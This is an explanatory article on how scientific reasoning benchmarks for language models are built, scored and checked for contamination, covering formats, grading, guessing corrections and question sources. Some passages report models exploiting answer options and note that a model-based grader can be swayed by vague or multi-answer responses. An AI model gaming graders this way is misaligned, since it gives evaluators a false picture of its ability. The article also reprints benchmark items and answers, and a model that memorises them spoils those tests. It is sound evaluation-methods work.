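# Designing benchmarks of scientific reasoning for language models

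## What a scientific reasoning benchmark consists of

A scientific reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of science problems with known answers and a procedure for marking a language model's replies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and answer questions by producing text. Researchers give a model every problem, mark its replies and report the share that are correct. They use the results to compare models, follow progress over the years, or judge whether they can trust a particular model with, say, an engineering calculation.

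A benchmark that serves one of these purposes may serve another badly, so its designers have to choose the purpose first. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union for people who test AI systems, tells testers to do this and then to define the "measurement construct", the exact ability they want to measure. One of its examples is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Scientific reasoning is a narrower construct and harder to measure, because a model that remembers the right answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

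### One problem and its parts

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a benchmark of 1,340 college-level materials science problems from ten textbooks and prints one of them with all its accompanying material. In that problem, the steel for a spring must have a modulus of resilience (the energy it can absorb per unit of volume and still spring back) of at least 2.07 MPa. Its Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, is 207 GPa. The task is to find the lowest yield strength (the stress at which the steel begins to deform permanently) that meets the requirement.

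The *reference answer* is the final result that a grader compares with the model's, here 926 MPa. The *reference solution* is the worked derivation behind it. It starts from U = σ²/2E, which relates resilience U, yield strength σ and stiffness E, rearranges it to σ = √(2UE), and substitutes the numbers to get √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) = 926. *Field labels* place the problem within the discipline, here under metals, mechanical properties and elastic failure. A *difficulty tier*, here "easy", classifies the problem by a stated rule. An *item* is a question together with its reference answer and labels.

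The grader is separate from the item. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines it with a formula in which the grader puts the question in a prompt, gets the model's response, extracts the final answer, and gives 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Extraction can pick the wrong number out of a long response, and "equivalent" needs a rule. Zhang and colleagues accept any number within 5% of the reference answer, so for the spring, anything from about 880 to 972 MPa is marked correct.

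Of the 1,340 items in MatSciBench, 1,025 are text only and 315 include an image, such as a phase diagram or a plot of a material's properties. The answer is a number in 1,236 items (92.2%) and a formula in the other 104. Reference solutions exist for 946 items (71%). The abstract of *MATRIX* reports the same numbers of problems (1,340), problems with images (315), fields (6) and subfields (31). It appears to be the same benchmark under another name, so agreement between the two would not be independent evidence.

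### From marks to a score

*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run over the same items can give a different accuracy, and testers often let the model try each item several times. Suppose a benchmark has four items and the model gets three attempts at each:

| Item | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Share right | Solved at least once |
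|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 3/3 | yes |
| B | right | wrong | right | 2/3 | yes |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | 1/3 | yes |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0/3 | no |
| Whole set | 50% | 25% | 75% | mean@3 = 50% | pass@3 = 75% |

*Mean@k* is the average accuracy over k attempts, here (50 + 25 + 75)/3 = 50%. *Pass@k* is the share of items that the model solves in at least one of k attempts, here three out of four. A single run of this set could have produced a score anywhere from 25% to 75%.

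NAAIMES warns that the choice between such figures changes what a test measures. Mean@k estimates how often a person who asks once will get a right answer. Pass@k measures whether the model can produce a right answer at all in k attempts, so more attempts can only raise it. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each item on each independent try, its expected mean@10 is 20% and its expected pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The pass@10 figure is useful in practice only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right.

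AI 800-3, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of items from the accuracy it would have on similar questions in general. Only the second figure needs an allowance for the choice of items. If the 1,025 text-only items of MatSciBench were a random draw from all problems of their kind, a score of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2-point gap between the two leading models in the 2026 MatSciBench paper.

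### Remembering and working out

The mathematics in the spring problem amounts to one square root. It is a science problem because the solver must first recall a formula the question does not supply, assume without being told that stress in the steel is proportional to strain up to the yield point, and reconcile two different units. Unlike problems in pure mathematics, which usually state their premises, science problems leave many of them to the solver, who must decide which law applies and which effects to neglect, and must often look up or remember a constant. Sometimes the solver must also read a missing quantity off a curve in a figure.

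Some science problems require little more than recall. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define knowledge retrieval as recalling relevant information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving something new from information through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, with most tasks somewhere between. They also point out that a single accuracy figure cannot show whether a model reached a correct answer by recall or by reasoning.

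*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model still gets wrong when it is given the facts. In an experiment called KRUX, first released in 2025, they gave each question to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that writes out long working before it answers. R1 then reduced its working to a list of general statements that left out the details of the question. They gave a much smaller model this list followed by the question, five times, with the statements in a different order each time.

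The main test used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers tested two off-the-shelf small models and versions they had trained further on worked solutions in mathematics and science.

| Accuracy on GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With facts from its own working | 34.2% | 29.1% |
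| With facts from R1's working | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After training on worked solutions | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| After that training, with R1's facts | 54.5% | 54.7% |

R1's facts raised the two untrained models' scores by about 12 and 15 points. Facts from a model's own working had almost no effect, so the gain came from the content of R1's list rather than from the extra text itself. Training on worked solutions helped less than the facts did. With both the training and the facts, about 45% of the answers were still wrong.

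That 45% is not a reliable measure of how much of GPQA is reasoning. R1 does not solve every GPQA question, so some of its lists presumably lack the needed fact or contain a false one, and the resulting failures are counted in the 45% too. It seems at least as likely that the figure is too low, because a list can hint at the answer. In one of the printed examples, the model has to pick the structure that plays no part in a gene therapy. R-loops are among the options, and R1's list includes the statement that R-loops "are not directly involved in spliceosome-mediated splicing", which is a general fact but comes close to giving the answer away.

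Li and colleagues checked whether the lists gave away answers. They reviewed the lists from 300 pieces of working by hand and found none that revealed a final answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice set, they also mixed each list with facts for five other questions in the same subject. Llama's score still rose from 47.7% to 58.1%, compared with 60.5% when it was given the right list alone. Because the mixture included the right list, this result shows that a model can find the useful statement among others, but not whether that statement was a hint. The KRUX figures probably overstate the benefit of knowledge somewhat.

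A further result casts doubt on whether knowledge and reasoning can be cleanly separated, even in principle. The researchers trained Qwen on mathematics alone and collected the scientific facts that appeared in its working on GPQA. When they quizzed both versions on those facts, the original model knew about as many as the trained one (72.3% against 73.0%). They also gave the original model facts collected in the same way from the trained model's working on MMLU-Pro. It scored 63.7% on that benchmark, against 59.0% when given facts from its own working. The original model seems to have known most of what it needed but failed to recall it at the right time, which suggests that part of what is counted as reasoning is recalling the relevant facts.

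Abdaljalil and colleagues studied the same question using pairs of problems. In one pair, the solver calculates the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, then the pH of a weak acid from its concentration and dissociation constant. Both problems involve recalling a formula, substituting values and computing, but the formulas are unrelated. The researchers tested 144 such pairs in five comparisons of a reasoning model or setting with a standard one. Across the five comparisons, reasoning brought a gain on 69 pairs, and on 63 of those it helped with only one of the two problems. The researchers conclude that 91% of the gains depend on knowledge, a figure they call an upper bound. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because gains were so rare that chance alone would make most of them one-sided. Reasoning helped on only 75 single problems out of a possible 1,440. If those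 gains had fallen at random, both problems in a pair would have improved only about twice, compared with the six times observed.

KRUX is therefore the better evidence, though it concerns small models. In the same paper, GPT-5 scored 82% on GPQA without help, and models released since then have solved nearly all of that benchmark. The practical lesson for designers still applies to newer models. A question that includes the formula and constants mostly tests derivation, while one that leaves them out, as the spring problem does with its formula, also tests recall.

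### Earlier benchmarks and a confusing word

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compiled college-level problems in mathematics, chemistry and physics when most benchmarks covered only high-school subjects and elementary algebra. GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) followed with graduate-level questions. MaScQA (Zaki and colleagues, 2024) added materials science, with 650 questions from India's entrance examination for graduate engineering courses.

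SciBench leaves a blank for the answer, while GPQA offers four options. The first format is usually called "open-ended", but that term has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues call the questions in MatSciBench open-ended because there are no options to guess from, although each question has a single answer that a program can check. In NAAIMES's terminology, an open-ended evaluation has many possible correct responses, typically because nobody can write down objective marking criteria. Graders instead use a rubric, which describes what a response must contain to reach each level. MatSciBench is not open-ended by that definition. Other writers call its format "free-response", or even "closed-ended" because the answer is fixed. The first meaning is the workable one for benchmarks with reference answers, where an open-ended question has no options but has a single, checkable answer.

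### The order of decisions

Most official guidance is about using existing benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES's guide doesn't cover how to construct a benchmark. Designers have to make an earlier set of choices, each of which limits the next.

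After defining the construct, the designer chooses whether questions will have answer options, because the format determines what sort of problem to look for. Zhang and colleagues kept only textbook problems that end in a number or a formula, which excludes every exercise that begins with "explain why". NAAIMES warns that once testers decide to automate the marking, they drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark. The designer then chooses a source of problems, which largely determines whether reference solutions will be available. After collecting the items, the designer can group them by field and difficulty, and see which groups are too small to support a separate score.

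The choice of grader depends on the kinds of answer in the set. Numerical answers need a tolerance, and formulas need a way to recognise equivalent expressions. Where reference solutions exist, the designer can also use them to find the step where a response went wrong. The last stage is an audit of the items, but it helps to reserve experts and money for it from the start, because any grader that relies on a wrong reference answer will mark correct responses as wrong.

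## Multiple-choice or open-ended questions

MatSciBench's spring problem requires the solver to produce the answer, 926 MPa. A multiple-choice version could list four values, such as 463, 655, 926 and 1,852 MPa, and ask which one is right. Test designers call the wrong options *distractors*. A solver who forgets the factor of 2 in the formula gets 655 MPa, and the other two distractors are half and double the right answer.

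Marking the multiple-choice version only requires comparing the model's letter with the correct one. The marker doesn't have to set a tolerance or simplify a formula, and anyone who re-marks the same letters gets the same score. The open-ended version takes more effort to mark but is closer to real use, since an engineer who asks a model to help design a spring has no list of candidate answers to give it.

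### What guessing adds

Suppose a model can solve a share p of the items and picks blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is

p + (1 − p)/k

A model that can solve 60% of the items and guesses at random on the rest will score about 70% with four options and 64% with ten. A score of s on items with k options implies a true ability of (ks − 1)/(k − 1), so a score of 70% on four-option items implies a true ability of 60%. Guessing also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15 points with four options and 18 with ten.

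The chance of guessing correctly depends on the rules of the test as well as the number of options. *MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes Chinese school questions in which two or more of the four options are right and the solver must name them all. There are 11 such combinations, so a blind guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

The formula for the bonus from guessing is accurate only if a model picks at random whenever it cannot solve an item. The options often raise its score by much more than random guessing would, so the bonus cannot simply be subtracted.

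### Help beyond guessing

*PHYX* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 physics questions with images, each in both formats, so testers can give a model the same question with and without its four options. The paper reports results for 16 models on 1,000 of the questions. The middle column of the table shows the result of applying the guessing formula to each model's open-ended score.

| Model | Open-ended | Expected with guessing | Actual with options | Difference |
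|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% | −0.5 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 45.8% | 59.4% | 86.9% | +27.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.2% | 56.7% | 64.5% | +7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.3% | 52.2% | 67.5% | +15.3 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 31.5% | 48.6% | 76.9% | +28.3 |

Guessing explains R1's gain from the options almost exactly, but less than half of o3-mini's. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct for the options, because the help they give beyond guessing varies so much between models. This extra help also changes the models' ranking. R1 ranked first of the 16 models on open-ended questions but sixth with options, while o3-mini rose from eighth to second. In these results, the best and worst models were 48 points apart without options and 59 points apart with them, although Shen and colleagues conclude that options narrow the gap between models.

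Options can help a solver with a calculation. Someone who has trouble rearranging the spring formula can put each listed strength into σ²/2E and see which gives 2.07. Someone who makes an arithmetic error can notice it when the result is not on the list. In the four options above, the distractors also help identify the answer, because 926 is the only value whose half and double are both listed.

Multiple-choice performance seems to depend on whether a model can reason after seeing the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and measured how far each multiple-choice score exceeded the guessing formula's prediction. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to open-ended performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view did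 much better than they did without options. Withholding the options until a model has finished reasoning works mainly for models that can then answer with a single letter, because a model that always writes out its reasoning will do so again once the options appear.

Comparing scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions is only meaningful when both formats contain the same questions. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) made the multiple-choice physics questions in *PhysUniBench* from the problems that a model other than GPT-5.2 failed in all 16 attempts, and used that model's wrong answers as distractors. GPT-5.2 scored 55.5% on these questions and 59.7% on the open-ended ones, but this gap doesn't show that options make questions harder.

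### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, to measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer. They then tested it on items it had not trained on, from benchmarks including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), MMLU-Pro (its harder successor) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge in 285 fields).

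| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Ability that would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The last column shows what share of the questions a model would have to solve, guessing on the rest, to match a program that never saw the questions. On MMLU-Pro, that share is a third. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, partly by adding distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options lowered the expected score from blind guessing, but they also seem to have made the right answer easier to tell apart from the wrong ones.

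Two items show cues the classifier could have used. One asks which components of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack, and the right option is much longer than the other nine. The other asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The right answer, zero, is the only option without the unit J/K.

Removing such cues is difficult. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its items were selected partly to make them harder to answer from the options alone, but the trained classifier scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

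A model taking a test may not use the cues that a classifier can be trained to find. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B without this training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In a response they print to the nitrogen question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, rather than the zero that stood out. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) used an 820-question set built to catch models relying on such cues, and found no sign of it in 12 models that saw both question and options.

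Models' success without the question also comes partly from real knowledge. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that models given only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 tests and could sometimes work out the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the written reasoning of newer models on school science questions. Where a model tried to reconstruct the missing question, its version matched the original 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

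The researchers also found simple shortcuts. One question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and a model chose "car engine" because the other options were all things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

If a model answers an item correctly without seeing the question, that is therefore a reason to inspect the item, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) automates the search for such items by having three models answer from the options alone and flagging items by majority vote. For judging how much a tested model gains from seeing options, a comparison like the one in *PHYX* is better evidence than the trained classifier.

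### Agreement with the truth

Chandak and colleagues then asked which way of testing best identifies the questions a model can answer unaided. They compared multiple choice with two ways of grading open-ended responses. In *answer matching*, a second language model receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and determines whether the response matches the reference. A *judge without a reference* receives only the question and the response, so it must determine on its own whether the response is right.

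Simple percentage agreement would flatter a poor grader. If a model gets 70% of items right, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. The researchers instead used *Scott's pi*, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and m is the average of the shares that each grader marks correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that approves everything, m is 0.85 and Pₑ is 0.745, so π is about −0.18.

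The first test used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by rule. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the test used the program's grades for its open-ended responses as ground truth.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
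| Judge without a reference (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion, because recognising the right answer is much easier than finding it. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often gave the model credit for the wrong items, so a plausible overall score is not enough to show that a grading method works.

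The figure of 0.26 is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. Answer matching grades the same response that the program graded, while the multiple-choice mark comes from a separate attempt at the question. Two open-ended attempts would also disagree on some items by chance. Chance can't be the main explanation, though, because it would produce errors in both directions about equally, and 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it failed to solve without the options.

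For questions with answers in words, the researchers used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (the 198 GPQA questions with the most reliable answers). Two of them, using web searches and calculators, independently graded about 800 responses on each benchmark from four leading models of early 2025. They kept only the questions that had a single right answer and that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

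The best matchers, which grade a response by comparing it with a reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed less still. Because the human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, these results don't show whether the references were right.

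### Effects on rankings and costs

The format also changed how models ranked. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on the filtered questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher when they had to produce answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, as did Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA-Diamond ranking. Open-ended questions lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20%, and the best model in this 2025 comparison reached only 60%.

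Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions does not always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares the formats on 850 pairs of responses to questions about the news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, but the models ranked in the same order whichever of three graders marked the open-ended responses. The gap between formats ranged from 11 to 22 points, so closely matched models could have changed places. Answer options are less of a problem for a benchmark meant only to separate strong models from weak ones than for one meant to measure how often a model will be right.

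Answer matching requires a second model, but Chandak and colleagues found that it need not cost more. Generating the responses accounts for most of the cost, and every model they tested wrote longer responses when given options. A model typically solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if its result was not listed. The total cost of answer matching was no higher than that of multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and lower with Llama 4 Scout.

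### Where multiple choice is better

The strongest reason to use multiple-choice questions is that the grader only has to check a letter, not interpret an answer. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, uses them to keep its scores deterministic and reproducible. If a benchmark uses a commercial model to grade open-ended answers, its scores may become impossible to reproduce when the company withdraws that model. Designers can avoid this by using a grader whose weights anyone can download.

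Even multiple-choice scoring requires finding the chosen letter in the model's response. No model that Ye and colleagues tested followed their answer format every time, so they used GPT-4o to read the choices. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that a program that took the first letter it found as the answer had put one verbose model's accuracy off by 26 points. Testers who run the model themselves can easily prevent this by restricting its output to well-formed answers, as Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*.

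Multiple-choice scores also don't depend on how persuasively a model writes, whereas a language model that grades free text might accept a vague response or one that lists several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test their matchers against such tactics. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that excels only under a language-model grader.

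Multiple-choice questions are useful in subjects where few answers are numbers, formulas or short names. Raman and colleagues give the example of a law question that asks whether a state court should apply federal or state law, where each option combines a choice with a reason. Their grading program could not mark a free-text answer to this question, because two people can give the same reason in different words. The options can also be part of the problem, as when an engineer has to pick the best of four available alloys.

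Designers who keep options can make them less helpful by pooling them. Eltahir and colleagues combine the options from several questions on the same topic and ask the model to match each question with its answer. With five GPQA questions and 20 pooled options, the best model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. By the guessing formula, about 3 of those 7.5 points are due to fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess now succeeds one time in 20 instead of one in four. The rest is presumably because wrong options are harder to eliminate. The researchers' claim that weak models lose most holds on the reading test QuALITY but not on GPQA, where two models in the upper half of the table lost the most, about 15 points each, and the weakest model lost only one.

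Pooling needs no new questions and keeps the marking exact. However, an option written for one question may also be a correct answer to another, so Eltahir and colleagues had three models screen the pools for such cases. Pooling also still tests recognition, since a model can identify 926 MPa as the answer to the spring problem by substituting it into the formula, however long the list of options is.

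### Removing options from old questions

Plenty of multiple-choice questions already exist, but deleting their options often doesn't produce usable open-ended questions. Many stop making sense, most obviously those that begin "Which of the following". Others still make sense but no longer have a single answer. For example, "Which treatment would make this steel harder?" may have only one right answer among four options, but a metallurgy textbook may describe half a dozen.

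Chandak and colleagues removed most of MMLU-Pro when they filtered it for questions suited to an open-ended format. A language model first rated how well each of about 12,000 questions would work without options, and some 5,500 passed. Human graders then examined a sample of 800 of these and accepted 493. If that rate held for the rest, little more than a quarter of the benchmark would remain. The researchers kept a larger share of GPQA-Diamond, 126 of its 198 questions.

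The law, psychology and history sections shrank most, while subjects with numerical answers took up a larger share, so the converted benchmark tested a different mix of knowledge from the original. Raman and colleagues used a looser filter that searched for telltale phrases and unfinished sentences. It kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. They acknowledge that a program still could not grade many of the questions that pass such a filter.

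A drop in scores is hard to interpret if no one has checked that the questions still have a single answer without their options. Chen removed the options from GPQA-Diamond questions and had a panel of five models compare the responses with the reference answers, but describes no such check. Across 11 models available in mid-2026, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Chen treats the drop as an effect of the format. But if the models had guessed among the four options on every open-ended question they missed, they would have been expected to score 63% on average, and the best model 83%. Guessing would therefore explain most of the average drop and about half of the best model's. Some of the remainder may come from questions like the 72 that Chandak and colleagues had to discard.

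Designers can fix some questions by rewriting them more narrowly or by listing every acceptable answer. Chandak and colleagues suspect that writing questions with one short, indisputable answer from the start is easier than inventing better distractors.

### Choosing a format

A designer can usually choose between the formats by asking whether competent solvers would all reach the same answer without seeing the options. If they would, and a grader can compare that answer with a reference, the question should be open-ended. Every problem in MatSciBench ends in a number or a formula, so nearly all of them should work as open-ended questions, and adding options would mainly let the model check its work.

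Multiple-choice questions are better when the answer depends on the options, when the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to choose between known candidates, or when every available grader can be persuaded by the tested models to accept wrong answers. Designers who use them should publish the chance level and the score a model gets from seeing only the options. Testing a sample of suitable items in both formats is also useful, because the difference in scores varies between models and no formula predicts it.

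## Where the questions come from

Every item in MatSciBench, including the spring problem, comes from a textbook. A designer can also commission new problems from experts or generate them with software. These sources differ in what an item costs, how likely its reference answer is to be right, and how much of the field the items cover. They also differ in *contamination*, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data.

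| | Textbooks | Experts | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, because problems and solutions already exist | High, up to a day or more per problem | Low per item, unless people check every one |
| Correctness | Mostly good, apart from copying errors | Good, but few people can spot the errors | Varies with the method of checking |
| Coverage | What courses teach | What the contributors work on | What the seed problems, papers or database contain |
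| Contamination | Likely | Unlikely until publication | Unlikely for new wording and numbers, though the source material is often public |

### From ten textbooks to 1,340 items

Zhang and colleagues listed the main subfields of materials science and then looked for widely used textbooks in each, with advice from specialists. They chose books that include solutions and are accessible online. Ready-made solutions save a lot of work, but online access makes it more likely that models have trained on the same pages.

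A character recognition program, Mistral OCR, turned the books into text and images. A second program extracted the example problems with their solutions and put each pair into a standard format. Experts then reviewed and corrected every entry, which was essential because a single misread character can ruin a problem. In one problem, the surface energy of an ice crystal is given as 25 × 10⁻³ J/m², and the task is to calculate the critical radius, the size above which the crystal will grow. Without the minus sign, the calculated radius would be a million times too large.

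Finally, the researchers kept only problems with a determinate answer, either a number or a formula. Some textbook questions need an extra instruction to qualify, and that instruction can reveal part of the answer. One question asks which phases (distinct solid substances) form when the clay mineral kaolinite is fired, and in what amounts. The MatSciBench version ends with a request for two numbers, the amounts of SiO₂ and mullite. This names the phases, so the model no longer has to work out which ones form.

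Expert review doesn't catch every error. One solution the researchers print, for the band gap of a semiconductor, has two terms in the wrong order. As written, the last line equals −0.349 eV, not the stated 0.349 eV. The stated answer is correct, so the error doesn't affect grading, but it could confuse anyone who uses the solution to find where a model went wrong.

The ten books contribute very unequal numbers of problems. Three general textbooks, by Shackelford (349), Askeland and colleagues (287), and Callister and Rethwisch (393), supply 1,029 of the 1,340 problems, or 77%. A fourth general textbook adds 61. The six specialised books supply the remaining 250, of which only 12 come from the book on polymers. A MatSciBench score therefore mostly reflects how well a model handles the exercises of a broad introductory course. Introductory books also tend to contain similar exercises, so designers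 who combine several of them should check for near-duplicates.

### Testing whether models have seen the questions

Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination with a method from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*. It measures how well a model predicts the exact text of a benchmark, in two ways. *Perplexity* is based on the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, given everything before it:

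perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1. For *n-gram accuracy*, a cruder measure, the tester cuts the text of an item at five random points, gives the model everything before each cut, and checks whether the next n tokens it produces, usually five or ten, match the text exactly.

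A good model can predict a textbook solution fairly well without having been trained on it. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT paraphrase each benchmark three times and compared how accurately models predicted the original and the paraphrases. In their example, a model predicts 38.47% of five-token sequences correctly in the original and 21.52% in the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. A large drop suggests that the model was trained on the original wording. Because paraphrasing can itself make text harder to predict, they also compared the drop on a benchmark's training questions with the drop on its test questions. MatSciBench has no separate training questions, so this correction isn't possible for it.

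Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They report values from 1.04 to 1.28 for n-gram accuracy and from 1.06 to 1.10 for perplexity, and conclude that the benchmark is free from leakage. The values have no units, so they could be percentage drops or ratios of the original to the paraphrase. Percentage drops of this size would be negligible, but a ratio of 1.28 would mean that the smaller Qwen model was 28% better at continuing the original wording, which would deserve a closer look.

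The greater problem is that the five models they tested included none from the paper's main comparison, because the method needs a model that the researchers can run themselves and their code could not handle very large ones. The smallest Gemma model solved 7% of the text-only problems and the largest 31%, compared with 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so a clean result for small ones is weak evidence about the models at the top of the table. The researchers could have run part of the test on commercial models too, because n-gram accuracy needs only a model's output, as Xu and colleagues point out.

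The method can also miss a leak in a model it does test. The developers of Aquila2-34B accidentally trained it on the whole test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues found that the model kept writing "The answer is" where the original has a row of hash signs, so its n-gram accuracy was low. Textbook problems are especially likely to reach training data in altered form, through solution manuals, lecture notes and homework forums.

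Confirming that benchmark questions have leaked does not show how much the leak raised a model's score. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies an n-gram test to MMLU and shows that models still get some of the flagged questions wrong. Models can also benefit from familiar subject matter without having seen the questions, and a search for memorised wording would not detect this. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) asked four models about crystal structures and counted the Google results for each structure. The structures that models answered correctly about tended to have more results.

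The safest policy for a textbook benchmark is to assume that some models were trained on part of it. Xu and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from recent material and keeping the test questions private or encrypted. Both are difficult with a book that has been in libraries for decades, which is the main argument for commissioning new problems.

### Unpublished problems from experts

The most ambitious recent example is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), released in October, which contains 50 unpublished problems. The researchers asked specialists across theoretical physics for problems related to current research, with known solutions that were simple to verify, difficult to guess and not available in the published literature or anywhere else. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon.

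These criteria exclude most of the results physicists care about, because they want to publish those. Some contributors used unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem requires calculating the "Page time", a quantity from the theory of how black holes release information, for a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. Two of the weaker models found that paper and used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, which is the kind of mistake the new version can expose.

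One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation, and the researchers estimate that a typical problem in the set would take a world expert about a day or less. At a day each, 1,340 such problems would take more than five working years. Simpler items take less time. The 1,435 logic examples in the FOLIO benchmark took about 980 expert hours, or 41 minutes each, according to a figure cited in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026).

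Coverage depends on whom the organisers know. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their own contacts influenced the mix, which includes seven problems in quantum field theory but only two in particle physics. They add that only some fields naturally produce hard calculations with checkable answers. The set's 50 problems are too few to compare models field by field.

The researchers tested five agents, each a language model with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. Every agent attempted the whole set once with web access and once without. To simplify grading, the researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas.

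| Agent's model | With web access | Without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49/50 (98%) | 46/50 (92%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46/50 (92%) | 46/50 (92%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34/50 (68%) | 31/50 (62%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27/50 (54%) | 25/50 (50%) |
| GLM 5.3 | 21/50 (42%) | 26/50 (52%) |

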